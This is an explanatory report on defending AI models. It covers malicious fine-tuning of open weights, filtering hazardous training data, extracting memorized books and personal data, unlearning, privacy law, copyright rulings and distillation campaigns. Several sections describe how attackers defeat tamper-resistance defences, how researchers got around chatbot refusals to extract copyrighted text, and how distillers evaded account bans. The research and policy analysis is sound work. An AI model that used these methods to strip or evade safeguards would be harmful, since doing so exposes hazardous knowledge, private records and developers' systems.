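Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood attacks at full strength. They then tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2 percent harmful data. The tuning helped in some cases. For one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score under the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But neither tuned defence withstood the full-strength attacks. Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the gap between developers' results and outsiders' results. Developers test a limited set of attacks, while a thief can keep changing the settings until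 something works. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that outsiders have confirmed is several hundred steps.

The newest designs simulate longer attacks. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which retrains a copy of the model for 300 steps to simulate an attack and records how much each weight changes. PATCHER then trains the original to refuse harmful requests even with those changes added to its weights, reusing the same changes for up to 1,000 steps before simulating another attack. This reuse saves a lot of computing, but the whole process still takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

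In the developers' own tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER's model complied with 18 percent of harmful requests on one benchmark after 2,000 steps of retraining, compared with 56 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. The two models learned mathematics about equally well from the same data. But the harmful examples used in the retraining came from the same collection as those used to build the defence. With examples from an unfamiliar collection, the figures were 71 and 76 percent. The second result is more relevant to theft because a thief chooses his own data.

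### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the hazardous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on filtered versions of it.

Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed, which covered about 92 percent of the collection. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then determined which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train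 the model.

It was hard to measure what the models had failed to learn, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a second test they had the models judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

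The models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a defence added after the original training.

The attack was still cheap in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two accelerators, or about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that good training material may be the real obstacle. The fairly harmless documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to get. That might stop a criminal group without scientists, but a government with its own weapons experts would have less difficulty.

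### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026) confirmed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works on a different subject. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, had picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

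Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on questions from two sets of medical exams and lost a little ability in biology. Filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, was much less effective and only reduced the equivalent computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. An attacker needed 13 times as much retraining to recover medical ability after the strictest token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

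In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adding one such step after every 50 steps of normal pretraining. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the retraining needed to match an unfiltered model from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. General ability hardly changed, but performance on biology fell slightly more than with filtering alone. The twentyfold increase is a large improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining and roughly as much text as 15 to 20 novels.

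These figures look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped retraining when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can probably make much of that improvement by learning the vocabulary and style of such articles, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* required particular facts. The amount of retraining a safeguard withstands therefore means little unless we know which test was used to measure it.

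The most direct challenge came in October 2026, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues. They retrained the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, after first rewriting some of the weights in a way that changed how quickly the models learned but not how they answered. After 293 steps of retraining, the rewritten filtered model scored 69.3 percent on the questions used for retraining, almost exactly the same as the unfiltered one. Without the rewriting, it scored 58.5 percent. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no protection once this effect is taken into account.

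Their results only partly support that. On questions that were not in the retraining data, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered one 60.0. Without the rewriting, the gap was nearly 15 points, so more than half of it disappeared. Learning the answers to particular questions is also easier than learning a subject. With only three runs of each attack, the remaining gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. The experiment still shows that a thief may need less retraining than *Deep Ignorance* suggested, and that the number of steps a model withstands is not a guarantee.

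Results also depend on how well a developer does the filtering. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss and another in which it failed for a narrower scientific topic. Developers often don't publish how much they removed, so outsiders struggle to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

### Supplying the missing material

A thief may not need to retrain a filtered model, because he can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal calculations on harmful subjects, made them fail even with the summary. But retraining the models and then giving them the summaries defeated every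 combination of defences.

How much this matters depends on what the thief already has. If he can find the right document himself, a model that only repeats it adds little. A model that could explain the document, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed would add much more. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and judging technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool is as useful as one that has the knowledge.

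### Why coding is harder to leave out

Filtering suits facts that appear in relatively few documents. Someone who has never read about a particular virus can't easily work out its properties, and the same seems largely true of a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for hazardous biology but has been unreliable against toxic language or a general readiness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

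Finding flaws in software is closer to a skill. A programmer who checks whether a program handles an oversized file correctly does much the same work as an attacker looking for a way in. A model can learn this from ordinary code, bug reports and discussions of why a program crashed. Even if a developer removed articles on hacking from the training data, a model that understood code well enough to repair it could probably still find many of the flaws. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model as a programming tool. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether offensive and defensive computer skills can be separated.

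The low cybersecurity scores in the TAR results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't settle whether a model has lost its cybersecurity skills. A model could forget the names of attack tools and still be good at reading code. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding security flaws, and filtering would probably help least if a model like that were stolen.

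### Would developers weaken their best models?

Any loss of ability from these safeguards affects every copy a developer runs, but they help against theft only if a theft happens. Competitors whose models keep the removed knowledge may also attract customers such as drug companies and university laboratories. These drawbacks are a good reason to reject TAR, which clearly reduces general ability. They are a weaker reason to reject filtering, which caused no measurable loss outside the removed subject in *Deep Ignorance*, although tests on small models may miss losses that matter in a leading model.

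Filtering is useful even if the model is never stolen. A customer who bypasses the refusals in the developer's own service will get less from a model that never learned the subject. Several leading developers have said publicly that they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

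Developers could also keep the removed knowledge available to customers they have vetted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users' models access to a separate database of sensitive material. A laboratory studying vaccines could then get full answers, while the weights that serve everyone else would still lack the knowledge. The database would need its own protection. The documents used in the researchers' retraining experiment come to roughly 150 million tokens, or about 600 megabytes of text. A thief could copy that much in under two hours even if only 10 gigabytes a day could leave the servers.

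A developer could also train a second version of the model with the filtered knowledge put back. This should be fairly inexpensive because a modest amount of further training can restore what the filter left out, which is also why filtering is imperfect. The developer would have to guard a second set of weights, but it could keep them on a few isolated servers with a very low limit on outgoing data. If 1,000 vetted users each received 30 kilobytes of text a day, the servers would need to send out only 30 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying 3.6 terabytes of weights would take more than 300 years, or more than 30 if the thief compressed them to a tenth of their size.

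This arrangement works only if few customers need the removed knowledge. Most people never ask a model about the genetics of dangerous viruses, so a developer could reserve that subject for a small group. It couldn't do the same with programming, because many customers use the model to write and fix code.

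## Can memorized training data be taken back out of a model?

Even after a developer filters dangerous subjects out of the training data, a model can memorize, or retain, particular passages from the remaining text, such as a chapter of a novel, an API key or somebody's medical history. Getting a memorized passage back out by prompting the model is called extraction. A developer that holds the only copies of the weights can reliably remove a passage by retraining the model without it, but this is usually very expensive. The developer cannot remove the passage from copies that other people have already downloaded.

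### How researchers measure memorization

The standard test is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A single try can mislead because a model usually picks its tokens at random, so its answer to the same prompt may differ each time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability p that one attempt produces those 50 tokens.

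p is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent. Even that threshold requires the model to give the right token an average probability of about 87 percent across the 50 tokens, and ordinary prose is rarely so predictable.

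Someone who wants the passage can keep trying. If each independent attempt has probability p of producing it, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the chance over 1,000 attempts is about 63 percent.

| Chance of success in one attempt | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | Practically certain |
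| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

A provider can limit how many requests each customer makes, but it can't limit someone who has the weights. That person can find the probability the model assigns to a passage by running it once, rather than prompting it repeatedly. If they already know part of a medical record, they could compare the probabilities of several possible endings, such as different diagnoses. The result is only a clue, because a diagnosis may get a high probability just for being common.

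### Repetition, model size and context

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could extract memorized training data from GPT-2. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with the model, selected 1,800 that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained the names, phone numbers or email addresses of private individuals, and some of this information had appeared in only one document.

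The same group then studied which passages models memorize. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the group's main finding that extraction rises consistently with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Longer prompts from the same document also increase extraction. From a 6-billion-parameter model, the group extracted 33 percent of the tested passages using 50 tokens of preceding text and 65 percent using 450. The tests deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to training data as a whole.

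Repetition has a particularly strong effect. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This is partly because p is the product of the probabilities of each token. If repetition raises the average probability of each correct token from 87 to 95 percent, the probability of getting all 50 right rises from 0.1 percent to nearly 8 percent. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce a private record that appears once than a famous novel, though the GPT-2 results show that it can.

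### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They started a new 100-token test about every ten characters, so almost every part of a book appeared in many tests. The table shows how much of two novels they could extract from three of the models. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was among the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

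| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p of at least 1 percent | The same book, p of at least 50 percent | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 percent | 43.3 percent | 0.4 percent |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.5 percent | 4.4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.3 percent |

An average doesn't show these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn from the whole collection, so a developer could fairly describe its memorization as rare. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's first chapter, the model produced an almost perfect copy of the entire book.

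The researchers also checked that they weren't mistaking good guesses for memorization. The Llama models reproduced nothing from books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only a few short, famous quotations from one test book. These included lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned from other documents. So if a developer deletes a book from its training data, its model may still reproduce the book's most quoted lines.

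### Extraction from commercial services

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers train them to hold conversations and to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot, and used it to extract more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four services. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals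 by Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied straight away.

These figures can't be used to rank the four services, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. The researchers notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the method still worked on some of the services.

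Further training can make a commercial model reproduce memorized text that it normally doesn't output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. Before any extra training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7 percent of each book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After training on novels by other authors, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words.

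The higher percentages should be read with caution because they include matches as short as five words and combine 100 attempts at each excerpt. When the researchers trained the models on one author and tested them on others, about three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. But chance can't explain the longest matches. Runs of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Training on machine-written stories had little effect, so the books were almost certainly in the weights already. As with dangerous knowledge, the developers had taught the models not to reproduce the text but had not removed it.

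### What a failed extraction shows

Extraction tests can miss a passage that is still in the weights, and they can also count a passage as memorized when the model could have predicted it without training on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each result with results on similar text that can't have been in the training data.

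One example uses OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from that data, the model produced the next ten tokens correctly about 7.5 percent of the time. It did so about 1.8 percent of the time for comparable passages outside the training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction rather than memorization, so ten tokens is too short for a reliable test.

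Comparing a passage's probability with that of similar unseen text can also reveal memorization that no attacker would find by prompting. For 50-token book passages, Llama 3.1 70B assigned comparable unseen text such low probabilities that a probability above a tiny threshold was enough to show memorization. The threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about a billion trillion attempts to extract, so it poses little practical risk on its own, but further training or a better prompt might raise the probability.

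Exact matching misses some near-copies that a reader would recognise at once, and a medical history with a misplaced comma is as revealing as an exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the model had no chance of producing a passage exactly but an 86 percent chance of producing a version within five small edits.

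### Filtering and retraining by the provider

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can quickly add an output filter, which compares each answer with protected text and blocks long matches. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions when about 150 characters match public code on GitHub. Filters probably explain some of Gemini's lower scores in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

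A filter can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with a few changed words. To recognise a person's medical history, it also needs a record of what to block, so the provider may have to keep part of the information it wants to suppress. Blocking a name is simpler but affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

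Retraining from scratch without the passage is the only dependable way to remove it. The developer must first find every copy in the training data, including quotations and slightly different versions. GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, and nobody would spend that much on a single request. Approximate unlearning is much cheaper, but more training may bring the passage back, as with hazardous knowledge.

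SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, reduces the retraining needed to remove a person's record. Suppose a developer divides its data into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by majority vote. If the record is in only one part, the developer has to retrain only that part's model. It also trains each model in stages, adding more data each time, and saves a copy before each stage, so it can restart from the last copy that was not trained on the record.

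In the researchers' tests, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image recognition task. It saves less time as deletion requests accumulate. If the data is split into 20 parts and 20 people each ask to delete one randomly placed record, their requests affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, of the parts. A single person's request may also affect many parts if their details appear on several websites.

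SISA is a poor fit for large language models because each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text. Retraining one of those models would still be expensive, at nearly $4 million (a twentieth of $78 million), although a developer could collect deletion requests and retrain a few times a year. No leading developer is publicly known to train its main language model this way.

### Copies that other people hold

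A developer that has published its weights can release a corrected version, and many users will probably switch to it eventually. But the old files still work, and people may keep sharing them for years, as they have with the smallest version of LLaMA. The remedy then depends on what the model memorized.

| Remedy | If the provider holds every copy | If others have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
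| Output filter | Blocks exact matches and some close ones | Users can switch it off |
| Retraining without the passage | Removes it, once the provider deletes the old model | Old copies keep the passage |
| SISA training | Removes it with less retraining, but usually gives a weaker model | Old copies keep the passage |
| Rotating a memorized API key | Makes the key useless | Makes the key useless |

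If a model has memorized an API key, the key's owner can rotate it without the developer's help. A patient can't replace a memorized medical history, because it remains true and readable. The patient's best hope is that the passage is hard to extract, but someone with the weights can try as many times as their hardware allows.

### Preparing the data before training

Removing duplicates from training data takes little effort, and it helps because models are much more likely to memorize repeated text. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained without the duplicates produced memorized text about a tenth as often as models trained with them. Removing exact copies isn't enough, since the same article may appear on two websites with different headlines.

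Developers can also search the training data for personal information. Software easily finds email addresses, card numbers and many API keys because they have a recognisable format. A paragraph about a neighbour's illness has no such format, and it may identify the neighbour without giving a name. These searches therefore work best on the secrets that are easiest to rotate.

### Differential privacy

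Differential privacy mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one record. Training must produce any given result with almost the same probability whether or not it includes the record, and neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

Suppose an observer puts the odds that a developer used a certain record at 1 to 1. If ε is 1, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72. The probability could therefore rise from 50 percent to at most 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73 percent. An observer who started at 1 percent could reach at most 2.7 percent.

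| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50 percent | Highest confidence, starting from 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 1 | 73 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 2 | 88 percent | 6.9 percent |
| 8 | 99.97 percent | 97 percent |

Practical versions usually allow a tiny probability, δ (delta), that the limit fails. To meet the guarantee, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise. A pattern that appears in thousands of examples still stands out from the noise, but a detail from a single example usually doesn't. This protection stays with the weights, so it also applies to a stolen or published copy.

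The noise reduces accuracy. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy, at an ε of 2. It scored about 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with about 40 percent for Google's ordinary model of the same size. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored 68 percent and the ordinary model scored 74. Google judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier. The large loss on trivia is unsurprising, since many trivia answers, like private facts, appear in only a few documents.

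VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization in the standard 50-token test, but its guarantee covers only a single passage of 1,024 tokens. If ten passages describe the same person, their combined guarantee weakens to an ε of about 20, which is practically no protection. A hospital could instead protect all of a patient's records as a unit, which requires more noise or more patients. It could also start with a model trained on public text and apply differential privacy only when training on its own records, which usually reduces accuracy less than using it throughout.

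### Erasure under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. The organisation must normally respond within a month, but can take two more months for complex requests. Deleting a record from a training dataset is straightforward, but lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the right also covers a model trained on that record.

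In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, and that a person's rights therefore apply to a service's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Board treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant for every person. The extraction studies support the Board's view, because a model that can reproduce someone's phone number must have retained it in some form.

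On July 7, 2026, the Board published draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation for consultation. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another, depending on what each could reasonably do with it. A hospital might therefore meet the standard for anonymity if it let a few researchers query a model on a monitored server, but might not if it published the weights for anyone to examine.

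The draft also describes a test for whether a conclusion depends on a particular person's data. The developer compares a model trained with the person's records to one trained without them. Suppose the person is a smoker. If both models suggest that the person has a raised risk of cancer, that conclusion comes from the population as a whole. If only the first model reveals the person's diagnosis, the diagnosis comes from their records.

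In their November 2026 critique, Brännvall and colleagues objected that the draft asks for tests but doesn't explain how to tell whether a test is any good. A failed attempt to identify someone may only show that the test was weak. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and a developer runs it on 1,000 training records. The developer should expect about one flag even if the model reveals nothing, and will get three or more about 8 percent of the time. So the test could easily miss two or three people whose data does leak.

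The researchers want developers to validate these tests the way laboratories validate medical tests, by trying them on cases with known answers and reporting what they can miss. For example, a developer could plant invented records in the training data and count how many the test finds. This would make a negative result more informative, but it still wouldn't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Board acknowledged in its 2024 opinion that tests against known attacks provide evidence only about those attacks.

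The critique also considers someone who asks for erasure after a developer has released a model. The developer's earlier test may have found no leakage on average, but that is weak evidence about any one person. If the developer has since deleted the training data, it can't repeat the comparison with and without that person's records. The GDPR requires an organisation to notify everyone who received the data of an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a developer that has published its weights usually doesn't know who has them.

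Regulators have stronger powers over models that a company still controls. Under Opinion 28/2024, a data protection authority may order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to delete the model. In a settlement announced in 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs. Lawyers often call this model disgorgement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists it alongside unlearning as an unsolved technical problem.

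### Does copyright law treat memorized text as a copy?

Courts have reached different answers. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a case against OpenAI that memorized song lyrics in a model can count as a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA, the German music rights organisation that brought the case, won again in the same court on July 31, 2026, against the music generator Suno. OpenAI's case is under appeal (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026), and the Suno judgment isn't final either, according to GEMA's lawyers, Raue (2026).

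The Suno case concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but still contains the work. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse text and data, but Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court did not extend this exception to memorized works.

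England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image model. The judge found that the weights did not store an infringing copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

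The disagreement may come partly from treating memorization as a property of the whole model. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found almost all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim* in the same weights. A court could reasonably find that a model contains a copy of one work but not another. Such a finding would require evidence about each work and make it harder for thousands of authors to sue together.

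US courts ruled in two 2025 cases that training a language model can be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Later plaintiffs can use the newer extraction results, though a judge may give less weight to text extracted only after a researcher bypassed the model's refusals.

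The EU's highest court may not resolve the question soon. Its first case on generative AI involves a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, and Google's Gemini. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended on November 3, 2026 that it reject the two questions on training. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also analyses how EU law applies to training and to the trained model, but his advice does not bind the court.

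If a memorized work is a copy, a court can order the developer to stop keeping it. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a penalty of €250,000 for each breach. Suno runs the service itself, so if the order survives an appeal, it could retrain without the songs, pay for a licence or withdraw the model. A similar order against the publisher of an open-weight model could stop downloads from the publisher's page, but GEMA would have to find and separately sue everyone else who holds a copy of the model.

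## What can be done once a dangerous capability or method is known?

A court can't make people forget a way of breaking into computers or of training a more capable AI model, though it can order a company to stop storing a song. Defenders can sometimes fix the weakness that a method exploits. They may also have time to prepare, because people who hear that something is possible may not be able to do it yet.

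### Knowing that, knowing how, and having the tool

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the risk. In a data hazard, the risk comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom noted that a well-prepared developer may need only the idea, since they can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed.

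A leak can therefore reveal that something is possible or how to do it. It can also give people a working tool, or access to its outputs, even if they don't understand how the tool works. The recent history of AI models that reason step by step gives a rough idea of how much each kind of disclosure helps imitators.

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The company did not publish the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

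The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Alibaba released one the following week. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how the model was trained. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a paper on a similar model the same day. So several well-funded teams needed only a few months to produce similar models once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, although some may have started earlier.

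DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming problem, a computer checked them, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for that problem. An early version that had seen no worked examples of reasoning improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a mathematics competition. Within days of the paper, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a small model to solve number puzzles with similar training, using less than $30 of computing. Their model was far weaker than R1, but a few researchers with almost no budget could now use the method.

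Access to outputs helped even more. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. The model scored 47.0 percent on the mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after distillation, which trained it on answers written by R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for distillation, but that same month a team led from Stanford University built a good reasoning model, s1, with only 1,000 examples of reasoning written by Google's Gemini.

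### EternalBlue and the patch that people didn't install

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows and wrote a tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. The tool could take over a computer across a network without the victim clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

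| Date in 2017 | What happened | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported | 0 |
| April 14 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool | 31 |
| May 12 | Criminals or spies released WannaCry, which used the tool to spread | 59 |
| June 27 | Attackers released NotPetya, which also used it | 105 |

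WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted around a third of National Health Service trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch.

Slow patching caused most of the damage. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. Few ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and had not patched for free in March. Some delay was understandable. A hospital may need to check that an update won't break the software that runs a scanner, and it can't easily switch the scanner off in the meantime.

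Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed the WannaCry outbreak on its first day by luck. He registered a web address that the malware was trying to contact, and WannaCry turned out to stop if it got a reply from that address. NotPetya had no such weakness. It also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole network of patched ones. The US government later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

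The March patch had already helped attackers somewhat, because a skilled programmer can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The Shadow Brokers then released a working exploit, so attackers no longer needed that skill, and WannaCry appeared four weeks later.

### Distillation, a leak through ordinary use

A competitor can collect material for distillation just by using a model and saving its answers. If the developer notices and closes the competitor's accounts, that stops further collection, but the competitor keeps the saved answers and any model trained on them.

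In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models over 16 million prompts (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). OpenAI has made similar accusations (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

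Those 29 million exchanges are about 36 times as many as the examples DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities to smaller models. Even if Anthropic had blocked 99 percent of them, 290,000 would have got through, and s1 was trained on only 1,000 examples. Broader skills probably take more examples than mathematics, but a defence that blocks nearly all exchanges may still let through enough to copy those skills.

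In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around country bans. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but do not claim it directed them.

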